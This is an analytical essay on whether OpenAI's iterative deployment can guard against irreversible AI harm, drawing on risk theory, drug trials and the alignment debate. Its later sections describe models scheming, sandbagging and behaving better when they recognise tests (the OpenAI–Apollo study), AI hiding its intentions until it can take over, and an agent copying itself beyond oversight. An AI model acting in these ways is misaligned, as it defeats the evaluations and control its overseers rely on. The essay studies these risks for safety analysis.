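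Still, Sutskever and Anthropic's founders were not new to the question, since they had all worked at OpenAI, which he helped found. He may also have had practical concerns. The first reason he gave for a possible change of plan was that superintelligence might take a long time, and a company without revenue can't operate on its investors' money forever.

His company does show that commercial pressure depends partly on how a laboratory thinks it will succeed. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever thinks that research now depends more on new ideas than on having the most computing power, and that his company has enough computing power to prove its ideas. OpenAI bet on ever larger models, which it could not have paid for without investors and customers. Its belief in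 larger models may therefore have made revenue necessary, which may in turn have encouraged early release.

### Do founders' assumptions last?

The explanation from startup backgrounds assumes that founders' early ideas can shape a company for years. Some research supports this. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features from their founding period even after conditions change. Later researchers called this imprinting.

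In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) looked for something similar in 100 young technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. They used interviews to find out each founder's original ideas about what would keep staff at the company, how managers would coordinate work, and what sort of person to hire. They sorted the companies by these answers into four models, which they named star, factory, engineering and commitment.

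The founder's model helped predict which personnel policies a company later adopted and when, and how soon it appointed its first full-time human resources manager. Baron and colleagues suggest several reasons why such a model might last. One is that policies often depend on each other, so changing one can make another less effective. For example, a company that spends heavily on training also needs to choose its recruits carefully and keep them from leaving.

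Changing a startup's employment model later seems dangerous. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), which summarised a decade of research on more than 150 startups, companies that altered their founder's employment model were three times as likely to fail as those that kept it. The change was even more disruptive than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider. Part of the difference may be because companies already in trouble are more likely to reorganise.

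These studies measured how companies treat their employees, and nobody knows whether ideas about releasing products last as long. If they do, OpenAI is an odd example. Its founders set up a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 with no plans for a product, and at first they intended to publish nearly everything. By 2023, OpenAI thought its original view of openness had been wrong, according to the essay quoted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

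Altman and Brockman could instead have brought an organizational model from their earlier companies. Baron and colleagues thought that founders might borrow models from other firms or even from family life. The model would most likely have taken hold in 2019 and 2020, when Altman had left Y Combinator to concentrate on OpenAI and the company was working out how to sell something. OpenAI was in effect becoming a startup four years after its founding, with experienced startup people in charge.

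### Which explanation fits best?

No single explanation covers the whole doctrine, because OpenAI assembled it over several years. Policy research best explains staged release. The need for money and the wish to control misuse are both well-documented reasons for the API, and Altman's experience at Y Combinator helps explain why OpenAI chose that kind of product. Startup habits probably influenced how closely OpenAI watched its users and how fast it worked, but they don't explain why it wanted to give schools and governments time to adapt. That follows more naturally from beliefs about AI.

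The claim that wide release makes AI safer is the hardest part of the doctrine to trace. OpenAI made this claim most strongly after ChatGPT had succeeded, when its experience, its leaders' instincts and its finances all favoured the same conclusion. Money best explains the scale of release, since none of the other explanations requires hundreds of millions of users. The leaders may still have believed what they wrote, because people easily believe arguments that let them do what they need to do.

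Internal records from February 2019 to June 2020 would help to separate the explanations. They might show who first proposed the API and whether anyone seriously considered limiting it to researchers. It would also help to know when Altman first used the overhang argument. If he was making it at Y Combinator, before OpenAI needed customers, it would be hard to argue that he invented it to justify ChatGPT.

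OpenAI's decisions are better evidence of its motives when those motives conflict. Suppose a trial with 5,000 users has already revealed most of what OpenAI expects to learn about a new model, and safety staff want three more months to fix the problems. A company that releases mainly to learn would accept the delay, while one that releases mainly for revenue would look for reasons to launch. If a publicly funded laboratory with no customers and no former OpenAI staff also chose to release its models early and in steps, that would be strong evidence that beliefs about AI are enough to produce the doctrine.

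## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

A three-month delay before a launch can be sensible or wasteful, depending partly on whether any harm from the model could be undone. If OpenAI can withdraw the model and repair the damage, the delay may lose more than it saves. If the harm is permanent, anything learned from it may come too late to use. Philosophers, political scientists and economists had argued about such choices for decades before OpenAI existed, often with nuclear power, chemicals or dams in mind.

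### Errors that leave nobody to learn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and death is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. He used the term existential risk for the global, terminal kind, where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples was a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it.

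A risk can be severe and still count as endurable. Bostrom put a world war fought with conventional weapons in that category because humanity could eventually recover, although many of the people caught up in the war would not.

Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential catastrophes. People learned to live with older dangers, such as poisonous foods, epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters like Bhopal, because these happened many times and survivors could change their habits and laws after each one. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to do this. He therefore called it unworkable to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", which is close to the startup method. He thought people had to foresee such dangers, act against them beforehand, and accept the moral and economic costs.

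He also gave reasons to expect them to do too little. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so people's fear of one is probably badly calibrated. And because everyone benefits when the risk falls, markets may supply too little safety. A company that delays a dangerous model bears all of the lost revenue but gets only a tiny share of the safety benefit.

Bostrom's argument rules out learning from the final catastrophe, but not from smaller mishaps before it. In a footnote, he noted that impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, though he added that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. OpenAI accepts much of his premise in wanting to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". The company hopes to avoid his conclusion by making its mistakes with weaker systems, which works only if those early failures resemble the later ones.

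Some writers deny that humanity could make a mistake it can't recover from. An essay published by IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of new technology, argues that humans aren't powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, and that they could recover from the errors of normal scientific progress. It compares worrying about existential risk to Pascal's wager, where enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability. The comparison is fair when someone invents a remote danger and multiplies its probability by the value of the whole future. But the belief that people always recover is based on past errors, and if humanity had failed to recover from one, nobody would be here to study it.

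### The danger in forbidding trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for years that too much caution makes people less safe. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he held that resilience is usually the better strategy.

Wildavsky reasoned in part that nobody knows most dangers in advance. When many people try new things on a small scale, some of them come to harm, and everyone else learns what to avoid. He called the opposite approach, in which nobody may introduce a technology until its results are predictable, "trial without error." Walter Olson of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wrote in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in Reason, that this approach requires regulators to know things they cannot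 know.

Bans can also move a risk instead of removing it. Olson's examples include people who use more saccharin when the government bans another sweetener, and travellers who drive because needless precautions have made flying more expensive. Similarly, a hospital might forbid AI from reading X-rays until it never makes a mistake. Patients would still face the mistakes of tired radiologists, but nobody would blame the ban for those mistakes.

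Wildavsky also argued that taking risks makes societies richer and that richer societies are safer, because they can afford better food, housing and sanitation. Martin Katzman, reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the Cato Journal, agreed that this was true on average but doubted that each extra dollar made a society safer. He pointed out that relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada.

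On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky wrote a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*. He asked whether the breakdown invalidated his thesis that no risk is the highest risk of all, and answered "I think not" (Wildavsky, 1979, *Trial Without Error*).

But he agreed in the book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from, rather than just react to the ones they could overcome.

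Bostrom and Wildavsky disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Neither denied that people learn from small errors, and both wanted prevention where recovery is impossible. They differed over how often recovery is impossible and how well anyone can foresee those cases. Wildavsky was wary of letting the smallest chance of irreversible disaster outweigh everything else, since that could stop almost any change.

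Katzman thought good risk management needed both anticipation and a general ability to respond to accidents. He recommended anticipation for familiar technologies that don't threaten catastrophe, and suggested that the ability to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones, whose dangers are hard or impossible to predict. This advice doesn't suit advanced AI well, because the technology is too unfamiliar for people to rely on predicting what will go wrong, and some of the possible failures would leave nobody able to respond.

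### Why waiting can be worth something

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why even someone who doesn't mind taking risks should be more cautious about an irreversible choice. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. It applies when a choice is hard to reverse and useful information is expected later.

Suppose a planner can flood a valley to build a dam worth 100. Left alone, the valley is worth either 40 or 140 with equal probability, depending on what lives there. A survey will show which value is right in a year. If she decides now, she builds the dam, because the valley's average value is only 90. If she waits, she will build if the valley is worth 40 and keep it if it is worth 140, so her average result is 120, halfway between 100 and 140. Waiting is better than building now as long as the year's delay loses her less than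 20.

If she could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, she would have no reason to wait, because she could build today and take the dam down if the survey showed the valley was valuable. The 20 comes entirely from keeping a choice open until she knows more, and Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. A planner who replaces every uncertain figure with its average will overlook this value and make irreversible choices too often.

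Publishing a model's weights is the kind of AI release closest to irreversible, because the developer can't take them back. Offering the same model through an API is easier to reverse, so the case for waiting is weaker, at least for harms that stop when the developer switches the model off.

Waiting before an irreversible decision helps only if information arrives in the meantime. In the valley example it does, because the survey goes ahead whether or not the planner builds. OpenAI maintains that much of what it needs to know about its models arrives only after it releases them. If everything worth knowing arrived that way, waiting would only postpone the same gamble, and Bezos's advice to make irreversible decisions slowly would achieve nothing. OpenAI and its critics can therefore agree about irreversibility and still disagree about where information comes from. Laboratory tests, small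 pilots and research into how models work all provide some information without a wide release, though it is harder to say how much each provides.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a developer spends an extra year testing an AI system that detects cancer, a patient whose cancer it would have caught in time may die. An existential catastrophe would affect far more people and leave humanity with far fewer options afterwards, but delay is not automatically safe, so a developer has to weigh both risks.

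### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose OpenAI has a new system with a 20% chance of being harmful. If the system is safe, releasing it now is worth 10 to society, and releasing it after testing is worth 5 because of the delay. The tests catch 95% of harmful systems, which OpenAI then doesn't release, and they never reject a safe one.

Take first a harm that costs 15 and that OpenAI can undo, with the 15 covering the damage and the repairs. Releasing now gives an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 15:

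0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5

If OpenAI tests first, it has an 80% chance of gaining 5. The tests miss one harmful system in 20, so the chance of releasing a harmful one is 1%:

0.8 × 5 − 0.01 × 15 = 3.85

A founder with a small online product is usually better off releasing now, which is why the advice to launch quickly serves founders well.

Suppose that nobody can undo the harm, and that it counts as a loss of 200 because it also destroys benefits people would have enjoyed later. Releasing now scores 8 − 40 = −32, while testing first scores 4 − 2 = 2. Testing first is now the better choice, even though the chance of harm hasn't changed.

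| Choice | Harm costs 15 and OpenAI can undo it | Harm costs 200 and nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 | −32 |
| Test first, with tests that catch 95% | 3.85 | 2 |
| Test first, with tests that catch 50% | 2.5 | −16 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on how many harmful systems the tests catch. If they catch only half, testing first scores −16 when the harm is irrecoverable, which is better than releasing without testing but worse than not releasing at all. With these figures, tests have to catch more than 90% of harmful systems before it makes sense to release anything that passes.

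OpenAI's doctrine could be right here. Suppose its tests caught half of harmful systems three years ago and catch 95% today because it released several weaker systems and studied their failures. If those failures cost only 15 each, releasing the weaker systems was worthwhile in itself, and it also made the dangerous system safe enough to release. A company that had released nothing might still have tests that catch only half of harmful systems.

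This defence works only if the releases improved the tests more than laboratory work or a small pilot would have, and if the improvement carries over to the more dangerous system. The result also depends on whether OpenAI knows how good its tests are. If the tests catch only half of harmful systems, a developer that knows this can decline to release and score 0, while one that believes they catch 95% will release, expecting a score of 2, and get −16 on average. OpenAI says it can learn only so much in a laboratory, so it has reason to doubt any high estimate of how many harmful systems its tests catch.

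### Many companies and one world

The example covers a single release, but OpenAI releases new models several times a year. Suppose each release carries a 1% chance of ruin, meaning a disaster that ends the whole process. The chance of surviving two releases is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. It falls to about 60% after 50 releases and 37% after 100. The policy as a whole would be reckless, even though each decision could look reasonable on its own because a 99% chance of safety sounds high.

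The risk may not stay at 1% per release. If lessons from each release halved the risk of the next, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 98%, however many there were. If growing capabilities instead raised the risk by 5% of its previous value each time, the chance of surviving 50 releases would be below 12%. Iterative deployment protects people from ruin only if safety improves faster than the models become dangerous.

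A developer can't learn much from ten safe releases about the risk it has been taking. If each release carries a 1% risk of ruin, all ten will be safe about 90% of the time. If the risk is 5%, all ten will still be safe about 60% of the time.

Consider an investor with 100 companies, each of which takes a 1% risk of failure 50 times. About 60 of them will survive. The investor can put the profits from those 60 into new companies, and the founders of the other 40 can look for other work. If the whole world takes the same risk 50 times, there is about a 60% chance that everything survives and a 40% chance that nothing does. The average loss is the same in both cases, but only the investor can expect a result close to that average.

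Katzman credits corporations and insurance with making much economic development possible, because they spread losses and so let people collectively take more risks. People cannot spread the loss of everything this way, because no one would be left to pay. They also could not learn from a market that the danger was growing. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could never collect.

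Most AI failures are not like this. If ChatGPT gives bad advice about a recipe, the damage doesn't spread to its other users, so an investor's tolerance of failure is appropriate. AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. A developer could reasonably accept a small risk of ruin from AI if doing so removed a larger risk of ruin from another source, but it would need evidence that AI would remove that larger risk.

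### Gates before greater exposure

Drug trials let researchers learn from people without exposing everyone at once. A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. In the United States, phase 1 then usually involves 20 to 100 people, and the researchers look mainly for a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects appear. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company can ask the regulator for permission to sell the drug only after these phases.

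Clinical trials are iterative, since each phase depends on what the last one found. But the company needs evidence before each increase in exposure, and it can't decide alone to continue, because regulators and ethics committees can stop a trial. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages, but it set the stages and judged the results itself. Its Preparedness Framework sets conditions that a model must meet before release, and OpenAI decides whether the model has met them.

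A trial in London in March 2006 shows why the first group should be small. Doctors gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within hours all six were critically ill with failing organs. They survived, some with lasting injuries. The checks before human testing had missed the danger, but the small first stage limited the harm to six people. The doctors had dosed the men a few minutes apart. If they had waited to see how the first man reacted, he could have been the only one harmed. European regulators later told researchers to leave such gaps.

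Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. Among 10 million patients, that could mean up to about 10,000 cases. Companies and regulators therefore keep watching a drug after it goes on sale. OpenAI is right that some faults appear only in wide use, but drug companies have to provide a good deal of evidence before they can sell a drug.

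This caution also harms people. According to Katzman, Wildavsky complained that exhaustive testing delays innovative drugs, and some patients die during the delay. Regulators partly accept this and often move faster when a disease is deadly and has no good treatment.

A small first stage limits harm only if harm grows with the number of people exposed. In the worked example, suppose OpenAI replaces its laboratory tests with a pilot that reaches 1% of users, takes as long as the tests, and always reveals a harmful system. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a harmful system causes a harm of 2 during the pilot instead of 200. The pilot then scores 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, which is better than laboratory tests that catch 95% of harmful systems. If even the pilot can cause the full harm of 200, it scores 4 − 40 = −36, which is worse than releasing the system to everyone at once.

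AI could plausibly cause both harms that grow with the number of users and harms that take only one use. Poor medical advice does damage roughly in proportion to how many people ask for it. But one malicious user among a hundred testers could start an epidemic with a model's help, and a model that escapes human control has to escape only once. Safety checks for such dangers have to come before the model's first use, including any use inside the company. Each new model is also more like a new drug than a larger dose of the old one, so its predecessor's good record doesn't justify skipping the early phases of testing.

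David Robinson made a similar demand after resigning from OpenAI, where he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. On 3 October 2026, he wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* that "the time for trial and error is over", as The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reported. He argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe.

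Shipping early and iterating is supposed to turn failures into lessons, so periodic failures are an objection to it only if one might be irrecoverable. Robinson thought that companies may not have time to learn from their mistakes with more powerful systems. His comparison to airlines and nuclear plants still leaves more room for trial and error than his slogan does. Both industries became safer partly by investigating accidents, but a new aircraft must be proven safe before it carries passengers, and a new reactor before it starts up.

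Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Robinson also wants new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when people aren't looking. Neither industry needs this kind of science. A drug's effects, for example, don't change because researchers are watching. OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

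### Altman's "bad things"

On 4 October 2026, the day after Robinson's essay appeared, Altman spoke to Brendan Bordelon of Politico for the first edition of its newsletter and podcast Decoded. Asked how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, he said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for people's freedom to use it. He added that some bad things would happen "as society figures out the resilience", according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026).

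Altman rejected the alternative of a single laboratory in San Francisco that would keep powerful AI to itself, prevent every misuse, and decide how to hand out the benefits. The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* reported that he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He would not accept it even for a promise of no scams and no major hacks, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with the technology.

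News outlets disagree about what Altman said about catastrophic risks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reports that he drew the line at "the really catastrophic risks". *סם אלטמן*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, also reports that he separated scams, misuse and hacking from truly catastrophic outcomes, above all a serious loss of human control over AI. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* took him to mean that he doesn't believe in the catastrophic risks. That reading is hard to reconcile with his statement in an earlier interview that the worst case could be "lights out" for humanity (Shin, 2023), or with his endorsement in September 2026 of Amodei's call to slow the development of frontier AI.

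Altman was more likely separating endurable harms from terminal ones, much as Bostrom did. His remark about resilience also resembles Wildavsky's thinking, though there is no sign that he drew on either of them. The distinction is sensible, though limited, because a society that refused every technology that helps swindlers would have had to refuse the telephone.

Many of the replies were angry. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the statement "freaking insane" and urged politicians to regulate the industry. The pollster Adam Carlson complained more specifically that Altman talked about accepting bad things "without specifying exactly what you mean". According to The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark*, Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether Altman meant the loss of tens of millions of jobs,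 a mass surveillance state or mass extinction, and called for a pause in advanced AI. The question about mass extinction is unfair to Altman if he excluded catastrophic risks. The other two are fair, because an economy could survive mass job losses or surveillance in some form while many of the people in it did not recover.

Other critics objected to Altman accepting harm on other people's behalf. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Altman shouldn't decide for humanity which bad things it has to accept, and the technology company Proton joked that it was happy to accept them "as long as they happen to you". Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash* quotes both replies and argues that AI companies should not escape liability for damage their systems cause. The victim of an AI-written scam, for instance, never agreed to accept the harm. Katzman had written in his review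 of Wildavsky that the least acceptable technologies are those whose harms fall on "a few hapless victims". He thought that lawsuits and compensation could make new risks more acceptable. Altman would have a better answer to Proton if his call for tolerance came with a plan to compensate the people harmed.

He also presented fewer options than there are. Clinical trials avoid both giving a drug to everyone immediately and letting one laboratory decide who may have it. A rule that required stronger evidence from developers as the possible harm grew would allow most of the uses he wants to protect. OpenAI's essay of 30 November 2026, which proposes safeguards before each capability threshold, is closer to such a rule than his October remarks were.

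People also have to be able to tell bad outcomes from catastrophic ones in advance, but two break-ins by an AI agent could look exactly alike on the first day and end very differently. The company that was hacked may restore its systems within a week, which would make the incident one of the hacks Altman is willing to tolerate. If the agent copies itself to machines that nobody is watching, however, the break-in may be the first step in the loss of control he says he won't accept.

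## Can small failures teach how to avoid a large one?

OpenAI's best answer to the problem of irrecoverable harm is that it expects to make its mistakes early, while its systems are too weak to do the worst damage. Altman gave this answer on stage to TED's Chris Anderson in April 2025 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). When Anderson asked why people had left OpenAI's safety team, Altman pointed to the company's safety record with systems that about 10% of the world used. Anderson objected that the issue was whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger, not its record, because people feared an exponentially growing power that might one day end the world.

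Altman agreed that this was important, but said OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". That January, Altman (2025) had written in his essay *Reflections* that gradual release is the best way to make an AI system safe.

This reply depends on the continuity claim, OpenAI's assumption that AI improves gradually enough for lessons to carry over. For small failures to protect anyone from a large one, five things have to be true:

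- AI improves in small steps.
- People notice when a system fails.
- The failures of dangerous systems resemble those of weaker ones.
- OpenAI and society have time to adapt between releases.
- Developers apply what they learn.

If each of these had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 59%. They aren't independent, since people can't apply a lesson from a failure nobody noticed. But the reply is weaker than it sounds if any one of them is in serious doubt.

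### Are the steps small?

Altman has a theory of why progress should be smooth. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, going from $10 million to $100 million of computing improves a model about as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion. That June he wrote that technological progress is "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back.

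The broadest measurements mostly support his view. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into a single score, the best model scored 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

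A single test can give a very different impression. ARC-AGI-3, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out what to do. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score was 0.5% at the time and 30% by late July. On 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which gives the fairest comparison.

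Both results can be right. The index averages many abilities, so one can jump while the others improve slowly. A score can also jump when the skill behind it grows steadily. Suppose a puzzle takes ten correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of such puzzles (0.6^10). At 80% per move it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Raising its accuracy per move from 60% to 95%, an increase of a little over half, makes its score about a hundred times higher.

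Many dangerous tasks are like this puzzle. A criminal who wants a model to break into a hospital's network needs it to get through a series of steps, and one failure can stop the attack. Models might fail at almost every attempt for years and then start succeeding within months, while the index rises at its usual rate. Testers can get some warning by measuring each step separately, but they have to know which steps matter.

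GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 the same day, when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the material the model has available while it works. The model was the same, so the whole difference came from the better software. A company that looks for jumps only between one model and the next could miss one like this.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's assumption of continuity is far too strong. He argues that there are phase changes between models, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats, though he doesn't expect AI to go overnight from being of little use to improving itself. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible past phase changes. He expects the most important ones to come later, and thinks dangerous abilities and failures of safety methods may well arrive together, because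 one would be a main cause of the other.

His past examples are less worrying than his prediction, since OpenAI got through all five without a catastrophe. But they show that people can reasonably disagree about whether a step was small even after it has been taken, as they still can about ChatGPT.

OpenAI can also choose how large a step each release takes. In April 2023, in a post quoted by Willison (2023), Brockman suggested releasing successive checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. He thought this would create a continuum of slightly better AIs, and contrasted it with OpenAI's "historical approach of infrequent major model upgrades". A company that believes small steps make AI safer has good reason to release checkpoints this way. But it would have to test many more versions, and testing each one less thoroughly could undo the benefit.

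### Can people see the failures?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth is concerned about failures that nobody sees. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he says engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. He thinks humanity probably survives if developers can make AI safe this way, so he looks for ways the process can fail.

One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on his dashboard. The programmers fix some faults but also stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth argues that training a model on people's ratings of its answers similarly removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful.

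People sometimes miss a danger because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works, and he shares the plans online, but he never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Other harms appear too slowly for early tests to reveal. A laboratory test of leaded petrol would have shown engines running more smoothly, but the damage to people appeared only after decades of widespread use.

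Leaded petrol is a fair example of slow feedback, but people did eventually discover the harm and stop using it in cars. Wentworth accepts that anything capable of killing everyone would usually be more obvious, because "dead bodies draw attention". He worries more about gradual harms that leave people less able to respond to the next one. His argument is mainly about what safety researchers should work on. If AI kills people only where trial and error fails, researchers should study those failures, even if they are unlikely.

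A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found a more direct problem with feedback. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations unlike the training, covering more than 180 situations, and counted covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

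The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be taking a test, and did so more often as training went on. When Schoen and colleagues changed those parts of the reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

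Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies half of its tests, the developer will measure a rate of 5%. If further training raises that share to 95%, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%. The developer will think the training has made the model ten times safer, although it still misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real.

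OpenAI could reasonably answer that this is a reason to learn from deployment, because an ordinary customer's request is not a test. That works for behaviour that does little harm and leaves a trace, but not for behaviour the developer must rule out before anyone uses the model. The study is also some evidence that developers can find hidden problems early, since the researchers discovered this one in models far from able to take over the world. But they relied on reading the models' reasoning, and they might miss the same problem in future models that reason in a way people can't follow.

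### Do later failures resemble earlier ones?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known argument that lessons from weak AI may not carry over. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. But nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, as Bostrom had also argued, so whatever developers learned from the weaker systems has to work on the stronger one the first time.

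Yudkowsky thinks small failures probably won't teach developers how to avoid a large one. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems will not appear until the system is dangerous, and others may return after developers think they have fixed them. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems in a laboratory, but they would have to predict which ones were coming, create them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still worked on more capable systems.

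OpenAI already plans to do some of this. It wrote in its 2025 text that it looks for chances to study harmful behaviour in secure environments, even when the risk is far from deployment. Such research is a better answer to Yudkowsky than learning from customers, but it also favours laboratory work over early release.

Yudkowsky restated his argument with his colleague Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and an online supplement. They divide AI development into Before, when an AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it can. Developers have to do all their testing Before. The supplement, quoted in a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), compares this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. He knows the townspeople can still beat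 him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

They think gradual progress doesn't solve this problem. Even if an AI moved from Before to After in a thousand small steps, its developers would still be relying on tests of systems that had no realistic chance of taking over.

In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives examples from space exploration. The engineers who built the Viking 1 lander knew that nobody could repair it on Mars, so they designed it to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including one to undo the update. Yudkowsky adds that software updates can't fix many other faults.

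NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, despite lessons from earlier probes and tests on Earth. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up during 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky accepts that the earlier lessons may have kept the probe from failing sooner, but argues that they weren't enough to save it, even though NASA understood the physics of space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

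Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that there is a first critical try, but argues that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant nobody could learn from earlier experiments. Researchers can build small models that show alignment failures and test methods for understanding what happens inside an AI. Developers also keep training models as they become more capable, so methods developed on a very weak system don't have to work directly on a very strong one.

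Christiano also thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Solving it would let them study other problems that deceptive systems would probably hide. He doubts that AIs would conceal their abilities for long, because training constantly rewards systems that do impressive things.

He is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, who had written in *AGI Ruin* that weaker systems could teach people a great deal. The two disagree mainly about how much of that knowledge will carry over to stronger systems. One person discussing Barak's post pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions matters only if it affects something the machine depends on. This is a fair reply to an argument based only on conditions being different. But Yudkowsky and Soares name a difference that seems relevant, which is that a system able to take over may have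 a reason to try.

An alignment researcher in the same discussion defended continuity by changing the dictator example. He imagined many generations of AI systems doing the work of an intern, then a manager, then a mayor, with real power at each stage. People would miss the problem only if every system hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thought it much more likely that people would see a series of growing failures. He admitted that AI might eventually be built so deeply into infrastructure that it could cause extinction if all the models turned malicious at once.

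Suppose a shop owner trusts a clerk with £10 and doubles the amount every week that none is missing. After 17 doublings, she is handling over £1.3 million. If she steals on impulse, he will probably find out while the sum is small. But he learns almost nothing from 17 honest weeks if she is waiting for enough money to leave the country, and increasing the amount more slowly wouldn't help.

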